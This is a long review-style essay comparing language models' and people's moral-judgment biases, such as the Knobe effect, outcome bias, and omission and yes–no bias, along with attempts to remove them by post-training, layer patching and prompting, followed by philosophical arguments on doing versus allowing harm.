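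If the censure account were right, the models' "yes" would be literally false. Someone who asked what the chairman had intended would get a condemnation worded as a description of his mind. The ranking task would help test this, because a model that used "intentionally" only to condemn should prefer the statement that condemns the chairman but denies the intention.

Sytsma and colleagues also asked 50 people to rate all four statements. Half agreed that the chairman was responsible and had harmed the environment intentionally, but also agreed that he was responsible and had not harmed it intentionally. None of the accounts above predicts this result. One explanation is that "intentionally" has two senses. In a narrow sense, a person does something intentionally only if he wants it or chooses it as a means. In a wide sense, it is enough that he does it knowingly and deserves blame for it.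 This fits an earlier study by Nichols and Ulatowski, in which people who denied that the chairman acted intentionally tended to mention his motives, and people who affirmed it tended to mention what he knew.

If "intentionally" has two senses, a model's answer may show only which sense it applied. A researcher could avoid the ambiguity by asking whether the chairman knew about the side effect and, separately, whether he wanted it. Answers of "yes" and then "no" in both stories would describe his mind consistently, however the model uses "intentionally". An answer that he wanted the harm but not the help would have no basis in the stories.

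The contexts in which people usually use "intentionally" could also matter. *The Side-Effect Effect and “Intentionally”*, a 2026 conference abstract, examines more than 7,500 uses of the word in a large collection of American English. Most concern violence, deception and other wrongs, and fewer than 10% are positive. "Intentionally harmed" may therefore sound more natural to people than "intentionally helped", whatever they think about the chairman.

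Language models learn which words tend to occur together, so if word association explained the Knobe effect, base models should show it strongly. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found only a weak effect in base models and a stronger one after further training. Word association also can't easily explain the whole human effect, because researchers have found similar asymmetries in other languages and for other concepts.

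### The same conduct with a different ending

In the outcome effect, only luck differs between the cases, whereas the chairman foresaw a different side effect in each version of his. Almeida and colleagues give the example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits and severely injures a pedestrian, and the other arrives without incident. People often judge the first driver more harshly. Philosophers discuss such cases under the name moral luck, the idea that the blame a person deserves can depend on things outside their control.

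Part of the effect may come from hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. If an accident seems likely in hindsight, the driver seems more negligent for ignoring the danger. Kneer and Skoczeń studied these judgments in people, and Almeida and colleagues repeated two of those experiments on the same four models.

In the first experiment, each respondent estimated the chance of a bad outcome in a story, then read either a neutral or a bad ending. The respondent then answered six questions about how probable the bad outcome had been, whether the person in the story had good reason to think it would not happen, and the person's recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment. People's first estimates did not differ clearly between the groups. After reading the endings, people who had read the bad one gave higher ratings for probability, negligence,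 blame and punishment, and saw less reason for the person's confidence. The largest of these effects had a Cohen's *d* of 0.83.

The models reacted much more strongly. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the ending affected all six judgments, with effects ranging from 1.43 to 5.97. For Gemini Pro, it affected only the two probability judgments, but just 28 of the model's 100 answers were usable. Llama 2's results also need some caution because its estimates differed between the groups (*d* = 0.60) before it had read any ending.

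The models' answers varied less than people's, which inflated their effect sizes but probably doesn't explain the largest ones. The average standard deviation was 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people. If people's answers had varied as little as the models', a human effect of 0.83 would have been about 1.5 (0.83 × 1.62/0.88), close to the smallest of the models' effects and about a quarter of the largest. This calculation is rough because it uses an average over models and questions, but it suggests that most of the models' effects were also larger in rating points.

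In the second experiment, each respondent saw both endings before answering, which greatly reduced the effect in people. Their judgments of probability, recklessness and negligence hardly differed between the endings, with effects of at most 0.26, but they still assigned more blame and punishment for the bad ending.

GPT-4 showed the same pattern more sharply. The ending had no clear effect on its judgments of probability, recklessness or negligence. In all 99 usable answers, it put the chance of the bad outcome at 50%, whichever ending it was given. It still gave much higher ratings of blame and punishment for the bad ending. Gemini Pro showed no clear difference between the endings on any question, but again gave few usable answers.

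Claude 2.1 behaved differently, as its effect sizes (*d*) show.

| Judgment by Claude 2.1 | One ending shown | Both endings shown |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to expect the bad outcome | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

When Claude saw both endings, its judgments of the conduct differed less between them, but still far more than people's did. The ending's effect on its judgments of blame and punishment grew. Llama 2's judgments became less like people's, because seeing both endings increased every effect except the one on its judgments of the person's reasons for confidence.

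GPT-4 and Llama 2 scored similarly on the usual measure of human-likeness, the correlation between a model's average ratings and people's. When both endings were shown, it was 0.96 for GPT-4 and 0.82 for Llama 2. But one model had lost the tendency to treat the unlucky person as more negligent, while in the other that tendency had grown stronger.

### When comparison reveals a mistake

Kneer and Skoczeń's second experiment suggests a way to look for errors without first deciding which moral theory is correct. People who see both endings mostly accept that the conduct was equally risky and equally negligent in each, while people who see only one judge as though the result had made a difference. If they would drop that difference on seeing the other ending, their first judgment conflicts with a standard they hold themselves. The same criticism can be made of people's answers to the disease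 problem.

By this standard, the outcome effect on judgments of probability and negligence looks like a mistake in people and a larger mistake in GPT-4. Users are likely to encounter GPT-4's larger mistake, because someone who asks a chatbot about an accident normally describes only what happened. GPT-4 treated the two cases alike when both were in the prompt, but that doesn't show it would do so for a user who described only one.

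Almeida and colleagues point out that if the outcome effect is an error, developers should try to reduce it, but doing so would not always improve a model's score on a test of human-likeness. As the model's effect falls from 5.97 towards 0.83, the model becomes both more accurate and more like people, so its score would rise. Reducing the effect below 0.83 makes the model more accurate but less like people, so its score would fall.

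However, a person who drops a judgment after seeing both endings may have gained information instead of noticing a mistake. An accident is some evidence that the conduct was dangerous. Suppose a reader thinks that the risk was either 30% or 70% and considers the two equally likely, so that the reader's estimate is 50%. If the accident happens, the chance that the risk was 70% rises to

0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7.

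The new estimate is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%, or 58%. If no accident happens, the estimate likewise falls to 42%. Two careful readers who saw different endings should therefore disagree by 16 points. A reader who sees both endings knows that the researcher attached them to the same conduct. Neither ending is then evidence about the risk, so the estimate should stay at 50% for both.

Nobes et al. (2023) give this possibility some support. They found that bad outcomes increase blame for accidents mainly because people judge the agent to have been more negligent, and they discuss whether hindsight bias or more rational updating explains this. A difference between the groups in Kneer and Skoczeń's first experiment is thus an error only if it is larger than the evidence justifies. To check this, a researcher would need the difference in percentage points and some measure of how unsure the respondent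 was about the risk. Cohen's *d* provides neither, so even a value of 5.97 can't show how much of Claude 2.1's reaction was unjustified.

A vignette can rule out this defence by fixing the risk. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) did something similar with decisions made by AI agents. Each of 256 invented tasks had two tools, and a long record showed that one was clearly more reliable. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, which happened to fail. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, and a new session of the same model read the lesson and the record before choosing a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the new sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

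In half of the tasks, the record included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The lessons had an effect of about 4 percentage points in these tasks and 18 points in the others. Nakayashiki counts a switch to the worse tool as a clear error only in tasks with this statement, because without it a recent failure might be a sign of a continuing fault. Most of the apparent overreaction to bad luck therefore occurred where switching might have been reasonable, but a smaller part remained where it was a clear error.

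Blame raises a separate problem for the comparison test. People and GPT-4 still blamed the unlucky person more when they saw both endings, so the test shows no conflict in their judgments. They may hold the considered view that results matter to blame. But Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* reports a 2014 study by the psychologist Lench and colleagues in which most people rejected moral luck as a principle while relying on it in practice. These people still blame the unlucky person more after comparing the endings, even though this conflicts with the principle they state.

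Llama 2 is a clearer example of how a judgment can be wrong even if it persists when a model is shown both endings. It was shown both and still rated the same conduct as more negligent when it ended badly. But negligence depends on the care a person took given the risk at the time, and the care and risk were the same in both endings. Whether the unlucky person deserves more blame is harder to settle, because someone can hold that causing an injury is more blameworthy than merely risking one.

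The comparison may also influence people's answers instead of only revealing their standards. When two stories differ in a single detail, readers can see what the researcher is testing, and some may give equal ratings to look consistent. Others may take the contrast as a hint that the detail should matter. Both influences could affect language models too, which might help explain why the same change of format reduced one model's effects and increased another's.

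Some evidence suggests that newer models have less hindsight bias. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models 90 everyday situations with two possible results each. The models estimated the probability of each result before learning what had happened and, in a separate session, after learning it and being told to set it aside. Hindsight bias would raise the estimates for results that had occurred, but GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash lowered them slightly.

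The instruction explains part of this, at least for Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose estimates were about 4 points higher without it. The situations also came from a public collection that may have been in the models' training data. Jhang did not ask about negligence or blame, so the study doesn't show whether these models would still judge the drunk driver who hit a pedestrian more harshly than the one who got home.

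## Does post-training create these effects, and can they be removed?

Models could have learned omission bias and the Knobe effect from human writing, since people show both. Yes–no bias is harder to explain this way because people show little of it. Any of these effects could instead come from post-training, so researchers have compared base models with their post-trained versions.

### Three versions of Llama

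In the last of their four studies, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which was trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat version had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not.

Centaur also had further training after the base stage, so further training doesn't always produce these biases. The aim of the training seems to matter. Centaur learned to predict what participants had answered, whereas the chat version learned to give replies that the company and its users considered good. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the second kind of training had induced the biases and that people's ratings of replies are not enough to detect them. One possible reason is that a rater who sees a cautious "no" can't tell that the model would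 also say "no" to the opposite question.

*Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) had earlier reported that models have similar preferences in moral cases with no obvious answer, and suggested that fine-tuning on human preferences might have instilled them. But models from different companies may also resemble each other because they learned from similar text. Study 4 tests the effect of post-training more directly because its three versions share a base model.

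However, it covers only one family of models. It also treats the chat version's post-training as a single step, so it can't show whether the biases came from the examples of good replies, the ratings or something else.

The base model's result is also ambiguous, because a model that answered at random would choose inaction half the time and say "no" half the time, and so would show neither bias. Random answering is a less plausible explanation for Centaur's result. In Schröder and colleagues' test, small edits that changed a sentence's meaning shifted Centaur's ratings more than the other models' ratings, so Centaur responds at least partly to a case's content.

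### The Knobe effect before and after post-training

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli made a similar comparison for the Knobe effect. They used 80 short scenarios, 40 with a harmful side effect and 40 with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates how intentionally Bill caused the deaths, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (fully). To match the number of people in an earlier study, each model rated every scenario 283 times, at temperatures between 0.85 and 1.15.

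The size of the effect is the average rating for harm minus the average rating for help. The table includes three more models that the researchers tested to see whether model size mattered. The human figures come from a 2019 study in which 22 people rated 20 of the 80 scenarios.

| Respondent | Base model: harm / help | Gap | After post-training: harm / help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.63 / 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 / 5.27 | 1.70 |
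| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 / 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 / 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 / 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 / 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.56 / 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 / 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 / 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 / 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.83 / 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 / 3.76 | 6.07 |
| People | | | 7.62 / 4.47 | 3.15 |

The gap grew in all six models, but only the two larger Gemma models ended with a larger gap than people. The Llama and Mistral models reached about half the human gap. Post-training brought five of the six models closer to people on this measure, while Gemma-2-27B went from almost no gap to nearly twice the human gap.

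Raimondi and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with model size, but only the Gemma results support this. The two Llama models had nearly the same gap, although one has about eight times as many parameters as the other.

### What a small gap can hide

The base models gave both kinds of scenario an average rating between 3.5 and 5.6. They may have understood the stories and judged harm and help to be about equally intentional, or the stories may have barely affected their ratings.

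The variation in their ratings makes the second explanation plausible. If a model picked a whole number from 0 to 10 at random for each scenario, a single rating would have a standard deviation of √10, and the average of 40 ratings would have a standard deviation of 0.5. In the three main base models, these averages had a standard deviation of about 0.6 across runs. A mostly random rater could produce figures like these, but the ratings were not completely random, because Gemma-2-9B's gap of 0.51 is too large to be chance over 283 runs.

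Random answers would also shrink any effect that the model had. If a model responds to the story in a share *q* of its answers and picks a number at random in the rest, then

measured gap = *q* × gap in the answers that respond to the story.

If a base model had the full human gap of 3.15 but responded to the story in only 8% of its answers, its measured gap would be about 0.25, close to Llama-3.1-8B's 0.24. In that case, post-training would have revealed an existing Knobe effect by teaching the model to answer the question.

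Control cases could separate these possibilities. If a base model gives deliberate harm a 9 and accidental harm a 1, it can do the task, and a gap near zero for side effects would mean that it lacks the Knobe effect. If it gives both a 5, we can't interpret its gap for side effects. Researchers could also show the base model a few completed ratings of unrelated stories first, since a model that only continues text may not follow the rating format without examples.

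### Layer patching

Raimondi and colleagues then tried to remove the effect without retraining the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer receives lists of numbers that represent the text, changes them and passes them on, and the numbers from the last layer determine the probability of each possible next word. The researchers used a technique called layer patching, which replaces the numbers at one layer with numbers from another model:

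1. Run a scenario through the base model and save the numbers that leave a chosen layer.
2. Run the same scenario through the post-trained model, but replace the numbers that leave this layer with the saved ones.
3. Let the post-trained model's remaining layers process the saved numbers and produce a rating.
4. Do this for all 80 scenarios, calculate the gap between harm and help, and repeat the procedure for every other layer.

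Patching at the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral-7B and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers found that the post-trained models' activations differed most between harmful and helpful scenarios in the middle and later layers. They conclude that post-training stores the effect in a small set of layers and that patching removes it with little damage.

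The first conclusion doesn't follow from the patching results. Replacing the numbers at layer 20 produces a hybrid of the base model's first 20 layers and the post-trained model's remaining ones. When the last layer is patched, almost nothing of the post-trained model is left, so the hybrid's gap should be close to the base model's. Patching should therefore produce a small gap at some layer even if post-training spread the effect across the whole model. A stricter test would replace only what a single layer adds to the numbers.

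The patched gaps were also smaller than the base models' gaps of 0.24, 0.06 and 0.51. A hybrid that gave every scenario the same rating would have a gap of zero. Raimondi and colleagues report the gaps after patching but not the average ratings for harm and help, which could have ruled out such uniform ratings.

Four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning checked whether patching had damaged the models. Compared with the post-trained models, average accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points for Llama, 0.2 for Mistral and 1.5 for Gemma, but some individual scores changed more. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, post-training had raised Mistral's accuracy from 42.6% to 55.9%. Patching lowered it to 46.1%, which erased about three-quarters of the improvement. Mistral's average barely changed partly because a gain of 5.9 points on another test offset most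 of this loss. Patching seems to have undone other parts of Mistral's post-training along with the Knobe effect.

The method also requires access to the base model, which many companies don't release.

### Do base models resemble people more?

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), is a much larger comparison of base and post-trained models. The Decoder reported on it in June 2026 in *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. The researchers assembled Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million answers that 208,021 participants gave in hundreds of experiments, and measured how well Qwen, Llama and Olmo models predicted each answer.

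Their main measure is the negative log-likelihood. If a model assigns probability *p*ᵢ to the answer that a person actually gave on occasion *i*, its score over *N* answers is

−(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

and a lower score is better. Base models scored better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, with Cohen's *d* of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, the difference for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

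This measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose 60% of people answer "no" to a question. A model that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability scores 0.69, while one that gives "no" a probability of 95% scores 1.23, which is much worse. A base model that favours neither answer could therefore score better than an assistant that correctly favours the majority answer.

Binz and colleagues found that overconfidence can't fully explain their result. If post-training only made models more certain, each model's most likely answer would stay the same and would match people's answers as often as before. But on tasks with a fixed set of options, post-trained models' most likely answers also matched people's answers less often.

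The collection includes few moral judgments. Of about 110 datasets that the paper lists as additions to an earlier collection, two concern moral judgment, one from the Moral Machine and one from Cheung and colleagues' research on omission and yes–no biases. Binz and colleagues write that post-training made predictions worse in every domain, most of all in reasoning and the psychology of language, but they don't discuss moral judgment separately. The study therefore gives a general reason to expect base models to predict moral answers better than post-trained models do, but it doesn't measure how much of the difference comes from effects such as omission bias.

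A base model could also predict the answers to thousands of vignettes better than an assistant does and still miss a particular effect, for example by failing to distinguish harmful side effects from helpful ones. This may be why post-training made models worse predictors in Binz and colleagues' study but gave five of the six models in Raimondi and colleagues' study a more human Knobe effect.

Whether base or post-trained models predict people's choices better depends on the task. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted people's decisions in games. When people bargained or played over several rounds, the base model predicted their choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In single-round games, the post-trained model was the better predictor about four times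 as often as the base model, and it was also better more often at predicting choices between lotteries.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training moves models towards what people approve of or what theory recommends, which helps the models predict behaviour when people act that way. Moral vignettes, like the single-round games, have no history of earlier moves. But researchers often choose vignettes because people's answers depart from a standard theory, so it is hard to say in advance whether models should predict those answers better with or without post-training.

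Post-training can also make models better at predicting people when that is the goal. In Binz and colleagues' study, Centaur outperformed its base model on tasks that were not part of its training, with an average *d* of 0.28.

### Four prompts against omission bias

Changing the prompt is an easier way to reduce an effect than changing the model. Lee and colleagues tried four prompts on the eight main models in their OMIT test. In this test, answering "no" to both cases in a pair counts as omission bias, and answering "yes" to both counts as action bias.

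The first prompt told the model to think step by step. The second asked for a tentative answer, then the strongest case for the opposite answer, then a final answer. The third asked for a tentative answer, then had the model imagine the case with the default reversed and judge that version from scratch before giving its final answer. The fourth had the model state its general moral position as a one-sentence principle, without the words "yes" or "no", and then apply it to the question.

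The table gives averages over the eight models. The last column can be calculated from the others, because a pair of answers with omission bias contains two "no" answers and a consistent pair contains one.

| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent | Share of answers that were "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% | 62% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% | 50% |
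| Argue against a first answer | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% | 68% |
| Imagine the reversed case | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% | 78% |
| State a principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% | 55% |

Thinking step by step cut omission bias by 16 percentage points but raised action bias by 8, so consistency rose by only 8. Models' answers still depended on the framing in 28% of cases, compared with 36% when they answered directly. When models stated a principle first, consistency also rose by about half as much as omission bias fell.

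Some models became less consistent as their omission bias fell. When Llama-3.1-70B was prompted to state a principle first, its omission bias fell from 11.0% to 1.4%, but its action bias rose from 4.6% to 19.4% and its consistency fell from 84.4% to 79.2%. With the same prompt, Qwen3.5-27B's omission bias fell from 16.5% to 2.3%, and its consistency rose from 82.1% to 89.4%.

The average for this prompt also includes one large failure, Llama-3.1-8B, whose omission bias rose from 49.1% to 89.6% when it had to state a principle. Without this model, the average fell from 27.3% to 10.9%, almost the same as with step-by-step thinking (10.6%).

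Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain models initially lean towards inaction. When prompted for a tentative answer, they commit to inaction early and justify it in their later reasoning. When prompted for a principle, they have a basis for the decision before they choose "yes" or "no". This explanation fits the averages, but the prompts differ in more than their order. Imagining a reversed case is complicated, and a model might answer the imagined case instead of the real one. A fairer test would be to prompt for the same principle either before or after a tentative answer.

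The researchers also examined 517 pairs in which a model had said "no" twice when answering directly. When the models reasoned step by step, 270 pairs became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 changed to "yes" twice (action bias). The models mentioned principles or duties in 61% of the pairs that became consistent and 62% of those that changed to action bias. Appealing to principles may help a model move away from "no", but it doesn't ensure that the model makes the same decision in both versions.

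Step-by-step thinking also introduced action bias into some pairs of answers that had been consistent. Across the eight models, the number of pairs with action bias rose by about 140. At most 73 of these had "no" for both answers before, so roughly half of the increase must have come from pairs that had been consistent.

The last column of the table suggests another explanation for the results. Because OMIT can't separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no", a prompt that weakens the habit will seem to reduce omission bias. With step-by-step thinking, the share of "no" answers fell to 50%, and omission bias and action bias became equally common. The models may have lost their preference for inaction, or only their habit of answering "no".

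### What a successful removal would have to show

The simplest test of whether a method removes the effect is whether the effect shrinks, but it can also shrink because the model ignores the story. The table shows made-up ratings, from 0 to 10, of how intentionally someone caused a result. In the two middle columns, the person foresees the side effect but doesn't care about it.

| Model | Deliberate harm | Harmful side effect | Helpful side effect | Accidental harm |
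|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 9 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Ignores the story | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Loses only the Knobe effect | 9 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The last two models both have a gap of zero between harmful and helpful side effects, but only the last one still distinguishes deliberate harm from an accident. Layer patching would need to pass this kind of test before anyone could say it removed the Knobe effect and left the rest of the model's judgment of intention intact.

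For omission bias, the equivalent requirement is that pairs move from "no" twice to a consistent choice, not to "yes" twice. The improvement should also persist when the meanings of "yes" and "no" change. GPT-5.6-Luna, for example, seemed nearly free of yes–no bias in the usual test, but Huang found that it tended to affirm at every reasoning setting and with several pairs of labels. A developer who tested only ordinary yes–no questions could therefore conclude that a bias was gone when another bias was masking it.

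Researchers would also need to test the method on cases that weren't used to choose it. Raimondi and colleagues picked the best layer for each model using the same 80 scenarios on which they reported its success. That layer may work less well on other scenarios, so a fair test would choose the layer first and then measure the gap on new scenarios. Researchers should also report damage to other abilities test by test, since Mistral's large loss on TruthfulQA barely showed in the average.

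Even a model that passed all these tests might not give good advice. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that developers first have to decide which biases a model should keep, because some help people decide well. Consistency also doesn't show that a model's moral judgments are right. In OMIT's case of the injured deer, a model would be perfectly consistent whether it always chose a quick death or always let the deer go on suffering.

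## Are the act–omission, trolley and framing effects mistakes in people?

We can't call someone's answers to the deer case mistaken without a view about what they should have answered. Someone who declines to act in both versions looks inconsistent but may be following a rule about their own conduct, and someone who consistently chooses the quick death may still be wrong about what we owe the deer.

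Researchers who study errors about facts usually know the right answer. Many people guess that a few pages of a novel contain more words ending in "-ing" than words with "n" as the second-last letter. They must be wrong, because every word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its second-last letter. No similar proof shows that refusing to push a man off a footbridge is wrong, so anyone who calls the refusal a mistake has to argue for that claim.

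### Three arguments that people are mistaken

Jonathan Baron, a co-author of the tennis study, treats omission bias as one reason why people's decisions turn out worse than they could. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An option with worse expected results is the wrong choice unless something besides results counts in its favour.
2. People also prefer harmful inaction in decisions that affect only themselves, where nobody else's rights are at stake.
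3. The same tendency probably produces both preferences.
4. Therefore the moral preference is probably a general habit of decision-making and not a response to a moral reason.

In a 2021 reply to critics, Baron and Goodwin cite experiments on self-interested choices to support the second premise. The third premise has less support. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested whether a bias about acting holds across both moral and non-moral choices. They also reanalysed earlier data on four kinds of moral dilemma and found that participants' willingness to act in one kind barely predicted their willingness to act in the others. A strong general preference for inaction should have produced a stronger correlation.

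Even a shared cause would not settle whether the moral judgments are mistaken. Fear of blame may lead someone to save receipts and keep promises, but they would still have a moral reason to keep the promises.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares moral intuitions to heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes misfire. Applied to acts and omissions, his argument is this:

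1. People who harm by acting usually have worse motives, and cause harm more surely, than people who harm by not acting. A rule that condemns harmful acts more severely therefore usually gives the right answer.
2. People go on applying the rule when motives and results are the same.
3. A rule of thumb gives no reason for a judgment in cases where its justification is absent.
4. Therefore it is a mistake to judge the act more severely in those cases.

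Many people accept that a doctor may withdraw life support when a patient requests it but condemn a lethal injection given at the patient's request. Sunstein sees no morally relevant difference between the two. He also discusses an experiment on car airbags by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff. Most participants preferred an airbag that left a 2% risk of death in a serious crash to one that left a 1% risk plus a 0.01% risk that the airbag itself would kill them. They accepted nearly double the risk of dying to avoid being killed by a safety device. But Koehler and Gershoff think this may be reasonable, because such a death also damages people's trust in the things that protect them.

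Sunstein (2005), in *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*, claims that we can identify moral errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. This is doubtful for acts and omissions. He assumes only that consequences matter when other things are equal, but someone can accept that and reply that other things are not equal when one option involves killing. To show that this person is mistaken, Sunstein would have to show that the consequences outweigh the objection to killing, which is the point in dispute.

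People often reject utilitarianism because it clashes with common intuitions. Singer (2005), in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, argues that this objection is weaker once we understand the role of heuristics in those intuitions. But a critic of utilitarianism can make the same kind of argument, because "save as many people as possible" might itself be a heuristic that works well until saving more people requires killing someone.

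*Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005) distinguishes mental shortcuts from moral rules that people deliberately maintain. A person who has compared how many people would die either way and still refuses to kill has not taken a shortcut, though the refusal may still be wrong.

The third argument comes from Joshua Greene, who led the brain-scanning study of trolley cases. In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene describe an experiment with two versions of the footbridge case. In both, the man's body stops the trolley. 59% of participants approved when the agent could drop him onto the track by flipping a switch that opens a trap door, and 31% approved when the agent had to push him by hand. The versions differ in personal force, which is force that the agent's own body applies to the victim. A later study found that personal force affected judgments across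 45 countries.

Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, set out Greene's argument in this way:

1. Personal force strongly influences people's judgments about trolley problems.
2. Personal force is irrelevant to whether such actions are morally acceptable.
3. Therefore at least one morally irrelevant factor strongly influences these judgments, which makes them at least somewhat unreliable.

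An experiment can support the first premise but not the second. Caviola and Greene acknowledge that the second is a value judgment, but they consider it common sense. If a friend phoned from the footbridge for advice, you wouldn't ask whether they planned to push the man by hand or drop him through a trap door.

Dale and Gawronski accept this argument but point out that it doesn't show which judgments are faulty. People may object too much when they have to push, or too little when they only have to flip a switch. Greene acknowledges this too. The experiment also doesn't explain why 41% of participants did not approve even of the trap door.

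Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, offers a second argument about which judgments to trust. Our automatic emotional reactions come from evolution, culture and personal experience, so he argues that we have little reason to rely on them for problems that none of these has prepared us for, and should use conscious reasoning instead. Greene holds that emotion produces the typical refusal to sacrifice one person for several and that reasoning produces the typical approval, so we should trust the approval more when a problem is unfamiliar.

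Caviola and Greene report that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area that helps bring emotion into decisions, reason well in general but approve of pushing the man more often than other people do. This suggests that emotion contributes to ordinary refusals, but it doesn't show that the refusals are unfounded. Emotions can lead people to the right choice, as fear does when it keeps them back from the edge of a cliff.

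### Doing harm and allowing it

Defenders of the act–omission distinction hold that two choices with equal results can still differ morally. Foot's view that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to bring aid depends on distinguishing doing harm from allowing it. In later work, she argued that an agent does harm by starting or sustaining the sequence of events that leads to it, and allows harm by letting an existing sequence continue.

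The distinction between doing and allowing harm differs from the distinction between acting and not acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives two disputed examples. An actor who fails to turn up may count as spoiling the performance, although he did nothing. Phoning a lawyer to cancel a regular donation is an action, but the donor may count as only letting a child starve. In most experiments on omission bias the two distinctions coincide, so the results don't show which one people follow. Sunstein's end-of-life example hints that they follow the one between doing and allowing. Withdrawing life support is an action, yet many people accept it, perhaps because they see it as letting an illness run its course.

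The philosopher Fiona Woollard builds on Foot's account to explain why the line between doing and allowing harm should matter. Without a strict rule against doing harm, other people could damage your body whenever this produced a better total result, and your body would not really belong to you. You also need permission to allow some harm, because otherwise everyone in need would have a claim on your body, time and money. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of her book, recommends it but objects that her way of drawing the line seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm.

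Other ways of distinguishing doing harm from allowing it also face counterexamples. One proposal is that you merely allow a harm if it would have happened without you. The encyclopedia describes Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample, in which a Gestapo officer tortures someone to death, but a colleague would have done the same if the officer had stayed at home. The officer clearly killed the victim. Such counterexamples show that the distinction is hard to define, as are many distinctions that people use competently.

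The best-known argument against the distinction, by James Rachels, rests on two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thinks Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan objects that this inference assumes a factor that matters in one case must make the same difference in every case. Frances Kamm doubts that the two cases are morally equal, because she thinks that if killing the man could bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

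Warren Quinn's reply is the most useful for interpreting experiments. He holds that doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it, but that an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die can still be equally bad. He compares this to our privacy rights against the police and against other citizens. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a citizen.

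In the tennis study, John had no justification in either ending, so someone who accepts Quinn's distinction can still say that recommending the dressing and keeping silent were equally bad. The students who rated the silence as less bad may then have made a mistake even though the distinction is real. They may also have rated the endings differently because they thought John's intention or causal role differed. When Jamison and colleagues repeated the study, participants saw harmful action as more intentional than harmful inaction and as more of a cause of the outcome. Those who saw more intention and causation also judged the behaviour more immoral.

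Vaccination is a harder case for defenders of the act–omission distinction. Woollard argues that the distinction protects people from others who would use or damage what is theirs for someone else's benefit. But a parent who vaccinates a child imposes a small risk to remove a larger one from the same child, so the child's interests favour the vaccine and nobody else's compete with them. A parent who refuses needs a different defence, such as distrust of the risk figures.

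### Using a person as a means

Turning the trolley at the switch and pushing the man off the footbridge both do harm, so the doing–allowing distinction can't explain why people treat the two cases differently. A common explanation draws on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a means to a good end is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. The agent on the footbridge uses the man's body to stop the trolley, whereas the death of the worker on the side track is a side effect of the rescue, since the five would be just as safe if he were not there.

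Critics ask why someone who cares about people should refuse to use one person when doing so would prevent several others from being used. Kamm answers that a prohibition on using people expresses each person's status. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five such killings, everyone, including the five, would be the kind of being that others may use in this way. The prohibition concerns what anyone may do to a person, even if following it doesn't reduce the number of violations.

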